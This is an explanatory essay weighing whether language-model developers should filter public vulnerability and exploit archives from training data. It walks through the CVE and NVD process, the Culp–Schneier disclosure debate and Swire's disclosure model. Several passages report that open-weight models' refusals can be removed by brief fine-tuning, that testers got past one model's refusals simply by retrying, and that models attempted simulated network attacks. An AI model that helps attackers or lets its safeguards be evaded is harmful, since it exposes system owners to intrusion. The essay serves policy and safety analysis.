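# Should Public Vulnerability Archives Be Filtered from AI Training Data?

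## What vulnerability archives contain and how models learn from them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Since the late 1990s, researchers and software makers have listed vulnerabilities publicly so that anyone who runs the affected software can learn about and fix them. Record archives describe the flaws, their severity and their fixes, while exploit archives hold attack code.

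Both are on the open web, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use open-web text to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The models therefore learn from the archives. Some people want developers to remove this material from training data, hoping to make models worse at breaking into computers. Others expect that removing it would mainly hurt the people who defend computers. Much of the dispute depends on what the archives contain, and most of their content is not attack code.

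### The public life of one flaw

Suppose a small company makes a file-sharing program called Larkspur, which many offices use. A researcher notices that Larkspur will send a document to any logged-in user who requests it, because it never checks whether that user has permission. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about it or has had no time to fix it.

The researcher reports the flaw to the company privately, giving it time to prepare a fix before the public finds out. This is called coordinated disclosure. Under full disclosure, the researcher would have published everything at once. The flaw then needs a CVE identifier. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a worldwide list that gives each publicly known flaw one number. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. A CNA is typically the maker of the affected product or an outside security research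 organisation, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose dataset *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks the list. Larkspur's maker is too small to be a CNA, so it applies to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE programme and serves as the numbering authority of last resort. If the company refuses to apply, or the researcher cannot reach it, MITRE will accept a request from the researcher, provided the claim is valid and nobody has made it before.

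The number starts as "reserved". It becomes "published" when the details are released, or "rejected" if the claim proves unfounded, and a published record can carry a "disputed" tag, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. The published record is short. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* lists three parts: the number, a brief description, and references to reports and advisories. Larkspur's description might be a single sentence saying that versions before 4.2 do not check permissions on document requests and so let one user read another's files. Real descriptions are similar, and some include a warning, such as this line in a copy of the list that the University of New Mexico hosts with the software OpenCVE: "The exploit has been disclosed publicly and may be used."

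On the same day, the company releases a fix and publishes an advisory, a notice telling customers which versions have the flaw and how to update. If Larkspur is open source, the fix is a patch in a public code repository. The patch shows which lines were removed and added, so anyone who reads it can see exactly where the permission check was missing. From this point on, the flaw is a known vulnerability.

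The record also flows into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST's analysts add detail, a step they call enrichment. They assign a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which weighs factors such as the attack's complexity and the privileges the attacker needs first. Larkspur's flaw would get about 6.5, in the "medium" band; "high" starts at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. They also assign a weakness class, which names the type of mistake, here "missing authorization". Choosing the class takes judgement. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports that NIST's choices matched those of the security company VulnCheck 59.5% of the time.

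Security companies then write detection rules, short patterns that monitoring software uses to raise an alarm when network traffic or a file looks like an attempt on Larkspur. To be useful, a rule must describe what the attack looks like from outside.

For some flaws, the researcher or someone else who has studied the patch also publishes a proof of concept. By then there would be half a dozen kinds of public document about Larkspur. One is an exploit, and two others, the patch and the detection rule, give a fair idea of how an exploit would have to work.

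### Who runs the archives and how large they are

MITRE runs the CVE List, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. Anyone may search the list, use it and build it into products for free, under the terms in the CVE Program's *CVE List Home*. CISA says network defenders and software developers rely on it. Attackers can also read it, as can penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems.

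The arrangement nearly ended in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE as saying it had found "incremental funding" to keep the programme going. CISA later attributed the episode to contract administration and denied that money had been the problem. The episode drew attention to how much depends on one list. O'Flaherty's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) recalls that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure.

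The number of new CVE records more than doubled from about 47,800 in 2025 to about 100,900 in 2026 up to 21 November, according to Epoch AI's monthly counts. October 2026 alone added 17,004. The CVE list began in 1999 and took until April 2018 to reach 100,000 entries, a milestone Rapid7 marked with *CVE 100K* (2018). Counts vary a little by source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's total for the year as 100,222 on 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU's as 97,664 the next morning. Both had already passed the 96,000 that a forecasting site projected in September for the whole year.

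A University of Bamberg dashboard listed 351,656 CVEs in total and marked 1,651 of them as known to have been used in real attacks. About 9,700 new CVEs were appearing each month at the time, so the total should now be roughly 400,000.

Some of the growth doesn't reflect more flaws in software. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and then assigned CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes. But the jump in 2026 coincides with AI models that can find vulnerabilities on their own. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, attributes most of the new records to AI-assisted searching.

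Submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would promptly enrich only the CVEs that meet its priority criteria, though the NVD would still list them all. The Hacker News (2026) lists flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities first among those criteria. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority" and has moved the old backlog to "Not Scheduled". It has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the CNA has already scored. If Larkspur's flaw came out this month, its NVD page might well hold little beyond what the vendor and CISA supplied.

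In September, CISA responded to the same surge with a framework for a "Quality Era" of the CVE programme, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the proposed measures so far have no targets or deadlines.

Exploit archives are smaller and more scattered. The best known is Exploit-DB, maintained by the security training company OffSec. VulnCheck keeps another, XDB, and many exploits are in their authors' own GitHub repositories. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's team curated about 20,000 public exploits and write-ups in 2025 and had reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026. The team has accepted only about 45% of the GitHub repositories it looked at in 2026. Defenders use this code to check whether a system is really open to attack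 and whether their detection rules fire. Attackers can use it as it is or adapt it.

### How the text reaches a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Over trillions of words, the weights come to hold much of the text's grammar, facts and common patterns, but not a searchable copy of it. The model may be able to reproduce Larkspur's record if it appeared on forty sites, but probably not if it appeared only once. Even then, the model will still have learned from thousands of similar records what a missing permission check tends to look like.

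Much of the text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, the training data combined public web material with datasets, some of them private, and with synthetic data that other models had produced. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, follows the instructions in robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and does not open pages that need a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. Anthropic also cleans and filters the data, with methods that include removing duplicates and sorting text with classifiers. The card's training-data section does not list the subjects, if any, that this removes.

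An exploit archive could therefore keep ClaudeBot away with a line in robots.txt or a login page. That would protect only the archive's own pages, and people copy this material constantly. The computing centre GWDG in Göttingen hosts a copy of *CVE List V5*, the CVE Program's official download, which the programme updates about every seven minutes. The New Mexico and Bamberg sites also reproduce records. The robots.txt file on cve.org does not apply to any of these sites.

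Vulnerability information also enters training data through code repositories. Developers train models on public source code to teach them to program, and GitHub hosts the CVE List, patches with the history of every changed line, and 14 to 20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks in a given year. Another source is textbooks, lecture notes, conference talks and blog posts that use old flaws to teach readers how that kind of flaw works. This group matters more than its size suggests, because an explanation of why an attack works probably teaches a model more than a bare record does.

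Developers train some models further after pretraining. One method, fine-tuning, uses a smaller, chosen set of data to turn a text predictor into an assistant or a specialist. A related method, continued pretraining, keeps training the model to predict the next word, but on text from one field. *CyberSecurity-100B* (WhitzardAgent Team, 2026) describes a corpus built for this purpose. The team used keyword filters and classifiers to select security-related text from Nemotron-CC-v2, a general collection of web text. The corpus holds more than 4.4 billion English tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes CVE advisories, Exploit-DB entries, detection rules and patches, which cover nearly all of Larkspur's paper trail. The team gives access only to academics with an institutional address, even though every document in the corpus came from public web data.

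Not every developer takes this extra step. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and thinks its cyber skill likely comes from general gains in ability.

### Ways to take knowledge out

Data filtering means removing selected material from the training corpus before a model is trained on it. A developer might drop whole sites, or have a classifier score each document and discard those above some threshold. The forget domain is the subject the filter is meant to keep out, and the retain domain is everything the model should still learn. If the filter turns out to have removed too little or too much, correcting the mistake is expensive because the developer has to train the model again.

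Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, but it may only hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

How much either method matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic, for instance, lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Whoever has the weights can remove the refusals or try to teach the model what the filter left out. The relearning cost is the data and computing needed to bring the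 filtered model level with an unfiltered one. A high relearning cost is one sign of tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard withstands such changes.

### The question

The question is whether the developer of a general-purpose language model should exclude some or all of the text in public vulnerability archives from the model's training data. Filtering would change only what the model learns in training. It doesn't require closing the archives, so Larkspur's record, advisory and exploit would stay online for anyone to read.

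That is a narrower change than it may sound, because models can also read records they weren't trained on. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, and by Epoch AI's counts about 74,000 of this year's CVE records came out after that month. Those records can reach the model only if a user pastes them in or a search tool fetches them, and records removed by a filter can reach it the same way. A filtered model with a web browser can open the Larkspur page, but it might lack the background to do much with it, such as what it would have learned from thousands of earlier cases about how people turn a flaw like this one into a working attack.

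"Filtering" can mean any of three proposals, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. One is to remove all records, advisories, detection rules and exploits, along with their copies elsewhere. The model would then learn little about Larkspur's flaw or any other catalogued flaw, though its training data might still include the patch, which sits among millions of ordinary code changes.

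A narrower proposal would remove only exploit code. The model would still learn that Larkspur had a missing permission check, how serious it was and which version fixed it, but its training data would not include the proof of concept. Whoever applies the filter would have to decide whether to remove the detection rule, or a textbook chapter that prints part of an exploit as an example.

The last proposal is to remove the material from the training data of only some models. A developer might filter the data for an open-weight model, which it cannot recall, but keep the archives in the data for a hosted model that it offers to vetted security teams. For the filtered models, the developer could remove the archives entirely or remove only the exploit code.

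## The case for removing the archives

Hardly anyone has argued in print for removing vulnerability archives specifically from training data. The strongest case combines the work of two groups that mostly write about other topics. Security professionals have disagreed for decades about how much detail to publish about a flaw. AI safety researchers have argued more generally for filtering out dangerous knowledge, and have mostly tested the idea on biology and medicine.

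Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, has come closest to acting on the idea. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The weights have been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

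Written out as premises, the argument for filtering is:

1. Many computers run software with known vulnerabilities long after a fix exists.
2. Exploit archives hold what an unskilled attacker lacks, which is attack code that someone else has already written.
3. A model that has learned from the archives can explain this scattered material patiently, adapt it and answer questions about it, for very little money.
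4. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without the classifiers that screen for misuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies.
5. Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to bring out than knowledge that it learned and that later training suppressed.

If all five claims hold, a developer should remove the archives before training, at least from any model whose weights it plans to release. The claims about unpatched machines and ready-made attack code come from the security profession. Government testers have measured how well models carry out attacks and how easily their safeguards fail. The claim about knowledge a model never learned comes from people who advocate filtering in general, and the direct evidence for it comes from outside cyber security.

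### Culp and "information anarchy"

Much of the argument is older than language models. In the year before October 2001, five computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, put part of the blame on the security profession in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw "without regard for how the information may be used".

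His evidence was that all five worms exploited flaws for which such instructions were widely available. The worms also used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. Vendors had released fixes before the worms appeared, sometimes a year earlier, but few people had installed them.

Supporters of full disclosure said that publishing the details helped administrators protect their systems, pushed them to act and put pressure on vendors. Culp disagreed on every point. He wrote that an administrator needs the fix and not the attack, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He pointed to the unpatched machines as evidence that published exploits had not pushed people to act. And he argued that vendors would become less open about flaws if openness always led to attacks. Culp didn't expect restraint to end worms, since some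 of the people who write them are clever, but he wanted to "raise the bar" at a time when "even relative novices" could build destructive ones.

The copied code is good evidence that worm authors used published exploits, but it doesn't show that they needed them. Culp also worked for a company that was regularly embarrassed by published exploits.

Culp was happy for researchers to publish which products a flaw affects, what an attacker could do with it and how users can protect themselves, which is roughly what a CVE record and an advisory contain. In Larkspur's case, he would have kept everything except the proof of concept and perhaps some of the technical detail. His essay therefore supports removing exploit archives but gives almost no reason to remove record archives.

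Culp was also writing about publishing exploits, and filtering them from training data leaves them online. An advocate who uses his argument has to explain why training a model on them would do further harm.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type, the data hazard, comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A working exploit would fit this type. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which is closer to a one-sentence CVE description. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to especially potent information, even if it is already public.

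Bostrom's argument about attention is that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to try and doesn't know which will work, so anything that narrows the search helps. This applies rather well to vulnerability archives. According to the Bamberg dashboard, attackers are known to have used only about one in 200 of the flaws on the CVE list. An attacker has to find a flaw that is present in the target's software, still unfixed and practical to exploit. A model trained on the archives could shorten that search, even though the archives are public.

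Bostrom catalogued ways information can cause harm, but he did not draw that conclusion. He left open how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because hiding something suggests that it is valuable, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

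But he also pointed out that people can respond by putting less effort into spreading certain information, without bans or secrecy. Filtering is a response of this kind, since the developer only declines to pass on the archives' contents.

### What a model adds

Suppose someone with little training wants to break into an office that still runs an old version of Larkspur. The CVE record is one sentence long. The proof of concept may not work on the office's version, and its author has no reason to help. Culp's novices could copy an exploit, but they were stuck if it needed changing. A model can explain what a permission check is, work out why the code failed and answer follow-up questions.

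Current models can also do much of the work themselves. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3 started with access to the network. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

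These runs are cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long run on the same network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that doesn't get as far.

Advocates of filtering can also point out that many victims react slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

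All this shows that a capable model is useful to an attacker, but not how much of the model's skill came from vulnerability archives. K3 also still had trouble with the hardest part of the job. When the two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

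### Weights that nobody can recall

UK AISI says that openly releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The safeguards built into such models are weak. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the institutes' tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

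Developers can train a model to resist tampering, but UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that this is because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper", which a little further training can remove. They hypothesised that harmful behaviour would be much harder to elicit from a model that had never learned the unsafe material, and an experiment with biology texts supported this.

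Other advocates of filtering start from the same idea. EleutherAI, the open-model research group that co-led the experiment, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that even a fully jailbroken model, one that no longer refuses anything, is unlikely to help much if it is "entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say that most current safeguards are added after training and are easy to bypass, so developers should shape abilities during pretraining. They tested this on medical knowledge.

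UK AISI's researchers rate training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, and they name cyber-offence among the subjects a developer might filter. The rating is their best guess, and the experiments they cite to support it are not about hacking.

*Position* (2026) warns that filtering techniques could serve censors, but accepts that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless someone supplies it through later training or in the prompt. Those exceptions are a bigger problem for vulnerability archives than for many other subjects, because anyone can download the missing text for free.

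The precautionary argument is that a developer can reverse filtering too much, but can't reverse filtering too little once it has released the model's weights. It can pay to restore the missing material through fine-tuning, continued pretraining or, at worst, a new training run, but it can't change the copies on other people's machines. On this argument, developers should err towards filtering too much as long as nobody knows how much the archives help attackers.

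Even if filtering delayed open models by only a few months, it would give defenders noticeably more time to prepare. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and in July 2026 it put that lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

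The precaution argument has a tension, though, because if the developer can easily put the material back, so can anyone else who has the weights. In biology, an advocate can answer that attackers may not have good data, and EleutherAI says it hopes for resistance against "data-scarce actors". People who want to teach a model about exploits have plenty of data. They may lack computing power or expertise, so the argument works only if relearning takes more of these than most attackers have, but no more than a large developer has.

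How much precaution is justified also depends on how bad a release would be. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Anthropic's April 2026 warning that the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that an open release of Mythos would have sped up attacks without causing a disaster. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is now "nervous about it".

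### The weakest premise

The weakest point in the case for removal is its assumption that a public archive helps an attacker much more when a model has also been trained on it. A filtered model can still look the pages up, and in EleutherAI's experiment, filtered models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included the relevant text.

An advocate of removal can reply that training a model on the archives adds skill, speed and scale. Speed and scale are real advantages, but they mostly come from using any model, even one that wasn't trained on the archives. A model can look up an exploit in seconds, and an attacker who runs a thousand copies of it offline can give each one a copy of the archive.

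The reply about skill is stronger, because a filtered model may lack the background to use what it finds well. EleutherAI's filtered models still did slightly worse than unfiltered ones when given the relevant text in the prompt, and the group suggests that the best performance may require both that text and knowledge learned in training.

Moonshot's benchmark comes closest to testing this in cyber security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the benchmark, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to produce a working exploit. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0%. The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, even though the model was given a good deal of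 information.

That partly supports the advocates, but the effect is small compared with the gains from the rest of the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot also removed practice tasks along with the text, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the text mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so the filter came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned from the archives in pretraining.

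## The case for leaving the archives in

The case for leaving the archives in training data also comes mostly from people who were writing about something else. Security professionals answered Culp within weeks, and their argument about publishing flaws still holds up fairly well. It is less clear how much of it applies to training a model on flaws that are already public.

### Full disclosure

In a reply in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The curve rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls after the fix comes out. It never reaches zero, because many machines stay unpatched. Schneier called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Both camps want to shrink it, but Culp hoped to do so by having fewer people know the details, and Schneier by making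 vendors fix flaws sooner.

Schneier based his case on what happened when flaws were kept secret. Researchers used to report flaws privately, and CERT, a clearing house founded in 1988, published nothing until a fix existed. Vendors had no reason to hurry, so many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier attributed this to economics. A flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. When researchers announced flaws without details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical" and started fixing them only after the full details came out. On this view, coordinated disclosure works because the vendor knows the researcher could publish anyway.

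One of Schneier's examples from 2001 was Intel's HDCP, a system for encrypting digital video. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in it but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and potential buyers had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's.

Schneier also argued that secrecy does not keep flaws from attackers, some of whom know about a flaw for months or years before the vendor does. Moshirnia (2018), in *No Security Through Obscurity*, quotes a similar argument from 1853, which defended publishing the weaknesses of locks on the grounds that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Schneier on Security's *Internet Shield* (2003) gives a later example. In many buildings with a master key, anyone with one office key and access to the lock could make a key to every office. Locksmiths had known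 this for more than a century without telling the public.

Schneier accepted a drawback of full disclosure, acknowledging in *Crypto-Gram* that attackers use published exploits. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure.

The larger problem with using Schneier's argument to oppose filtering is that the pressure on vendors comes from publication. A public exploit embarrasses Larkspur's maker just as much whether or not a language model has trained on it. Culp's argument has the same gap when used to support filtering.

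Some of Schneier's argument applies to filtering training data. He wrote that people who don't know about a public flaw make security decisions with "substandard data". An office manager is in that position if she asks a chatbot whether Larkspur 4.1 is safe and gets a vague answer because the chatbot's developer filtered out the record. A search tool would solve the problem if the chatbot has one and uses it.

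Schneier conceded to Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, because software can "separate skill from ability," letting people who don't understand an attack carry it out with a tool someone else wrote. This supports the case for filtering, since a model that produces working attacks on request looks a lot like such a tool. But Schneier defended researchers who publish demonstration code, and thought most security tools had both good and bad uses. When in doubt, he preferred to get information to the people who needed it, even if attackers got it too.

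### Kerckhoffs's principle

Opponents of secrecy often cite a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883. In the rough translation given in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002), a cipher system "must not require secrecy", and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, the secret value each user chooses, has to stay hidden.

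*Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, explains why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. And if someone picks a key at random, people can calculate how much work it would take to guess. A software flaw is a bad secret on both counts. Every unpatched copy of Larkspur has the same missing permission check, and nobody can calculate how long it will take a stranger to notice it.

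The principle only forbids relying on secrecy, though, and Schneier (2002) pointed out that it doesn't require anyone to publish. Publishing helps when many capable people will examine the system, and when others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from its mistakes. Missile guidance doesn't meet the second condition, so Schneier thought governments should keep it classified. Vulnerability archives easily meet both, since thousands of researchers study them and every software maker can learn from them.

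Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to keep the archives open but a weaker reason to train models on them, because a developer can filter its data without anyone relying on the filter for security. Larkspur's maker should still fix the flaw, and its customers should still install the fix. The principle would count against filtering if they treated the filter as a substitute for patching.

### Swire's model

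Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when secrecy helps security, since soldiers tend to depend on it and cryptographers tend to distrust it. His paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it stops working once a trespasser has survived it or told friends where it is. Hiding a defence therefore helps most against a first attack, and helps less the more often attackers can try, learn from the attempt and share what they learned.

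Most computer attacks are repeated attacks. Someone can easily probe a firewall thousands of times, or buy a copy of a popular program and experiment on it at home. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) argued on the Full Disclosure mailing list that hardly any attacks on software are first-time attacks, because an attacker can run any program as many times as the attack requires. Swire answered that this isn't always possible, for example when the software runs on someone else's system.

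By 2004 Swire had added a table that sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the table.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: depends on which side gains more | Military: keep secret |

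Open-source programmers assume that attackers will learn little from published code while outside reviewers will improve it. An army that publishes the position of its minefields mainly helps the enemy. Swire's table compares such cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Its entries are only "high" or "low", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes, so it can show what a decision depends on but can't settle a close case.

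### A model that has read an exploit archive

A developer might train a model on an exploit archive that includes Larkspur's proof of concept. Applying Swire's table to this case means treating the training as the disclosure and asking what it adds to an archive that is already online.

Attackers seem to learn little from a model trained on these archives, because they could already find the exploits with a search engine. Boyd (*Protecting Sensitive Information*, 2011) would object, as Bostrom might, that drawing attention to sensitive material can add to the harm.

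Defenders seem to learn little as well, and for the same reason. Larkspur's customers could have read the advisory.

Many offices run the same program, and an attacker can install a copy and practise on it repeatedly. Secrecy would therefore be a poor defence, even if filtering could provide it. A model makes repetition easier still, since it can keep trying variations of an attack.

On these answers, training on the archive belongs in the public-domain box. It makes little difference to either side, and so would filtering.

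Security experts told Swire, however, that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. "Script kiddies", attackers who follow other people's instructions, might get as far as step 23, find that it didn't work, and lack a skilled hacker's ability to get round the problem. Swire concluded that obscurity had a "practical, albeit limited, benefit".

Swire's table counts what people learn from a disclosure, which made sense when a document could only help someone who read and understood it. His work predates tools that can act on a document's contents. A model may be able to repair step 23 and continue without its user learning anything.

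PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company's blog, describes this change from the attackers' side. AI has made it "dramatically cheaper" to turn small pieces of public information into working exploits, and the time it takes others to reconstruct a flaw after it is fixed is shrinking quickly. This is the main reply to the argument that filtering is pointless because the information is already public.

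The table still works if its entries describe what people become able to do. Unskilled attackers may then gain a lot from a model trained on the archive, but so may unskilled defenders, since an office with no security staff could use the model to check its own copy of Larkspur. That moves the case from the public-domain box to the information-sharing box, where the answer depends on which side gains more.

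Swire concluded that disclosure does more for defenders when there are many separate users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. Larkspur's customers fit that description well. But these conditions are reasons for a public warning, which Larkspur's customers got when the advisory came out. The conditions don't show that offices will make better use of a capable model than their attackers will.

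The move to the information-sharing box also depends on the model getting its skill from the archive. A good general programmer might get past step 23 without studying old exploits, and so might a model, as Anthropic suspects of Opus 5. If so, training on the archive adds little for either side, and the case goes back to the public-domain box even though the model is dangerous.

### Other sources

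An attacker who can't get help from a filtered model can use another model, or give the filtered one the exploit from the archive. Filtering therefore helps only to the extent that these alternatives are less useful to the attacker than an unfiltered model would be.

Some developers already measure risk this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, lists the thresholds at which each company treats a model's cyber abilities as dangerous. Amazon counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". By that standard, a model adds nothing by reciting Larkspur's proof of concept, though it might add a good deal by adapting it to a version its author never tested.

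The argument's strength depends on how capable the available substitute is. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained before it adopted its filter, is still available, but it did so much worse than the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit benchmark that an attacker would have no good reason to go back to it. A rival's unfiltered model of similar strength to K3.1 Pro would be a real substitute. The argument is therefore a much better excuse for developers who are behind the leaders than for the leaders.

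The argument that attackers can switch to another developer's model is also weaker when applied to all developers together. If each one leaves the archives in because the others do, attackers will always have an unfiltered model to use. Attackers would have no future unfiltered models to switch to if all the leading open-weight developers filtered out the archives, though they could still download the archives themselves.

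If attackers can easily replace what a filter removes, security teams can too, and filtering does them little harm. An advocate who says filtering would harm defenders without stopping attackers has to explain why attackers would find replacements more easily. One plausible reason is that a hospital may allow its staff only one approved model, while a criminal can download anything. A criminal may also have more time to get a model to work than an administrator who looks after Larkspur along with fifty other programs.

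### The same knowledge on both sides

The Frontier Model Forum calls the use of language models in cyber security inherently dual-use, because the ability to find a weakness helps both attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to patch it. Schneier argued that demonstration code is the only way to check that a vendor's patch works. If so, removing exploits from training data would deprive defenders of a means of testing patches that advisories can't replace.

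The obvious objection is Culp's aspirin analogy, since most of Larkspur's customers need only the fix. Penetration testers, researchers and the people who write patches and detection rules are a smaller group, but they need exploits, and everyone else depends on their work.

Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, but they may not gain equally from it. PentesterLab thinks defenders still have the advantage, because AI also helps them understand reports, review code and deploy fixes, while attackers must find targets that haven't updated. This argument is more convincing for a well-run software project than for an office that hasn't updated Larkspur in three years.

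### Old flaws in new code

Language models also write software, and a model that has never been trained on descriptions of flaws caused by missing permission checks might write a file-sharing program without such checks. Filtering would then create vulnerabilities as well as hide knowledge of them. Schneier made the same argument about people, saying that without publication the security community would keep "making the same mistakes over and over".

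The worry is reasonable, but no evidence has turned up that filtering affects language models this way. Schneier was writing about people and reported no experiment.

A filtered model could also learn good habits from the rest of its training data, which would still contain a great deal of code that checks permissions correctly, and perhaps the Larkspur patch. If the developer removed only exploit code, the descriptions of what went wrong would also remain. The worry is therefore mostly about removing whole archives. Even then, a model might learn to write permission checks without learning what happens when they are missing.

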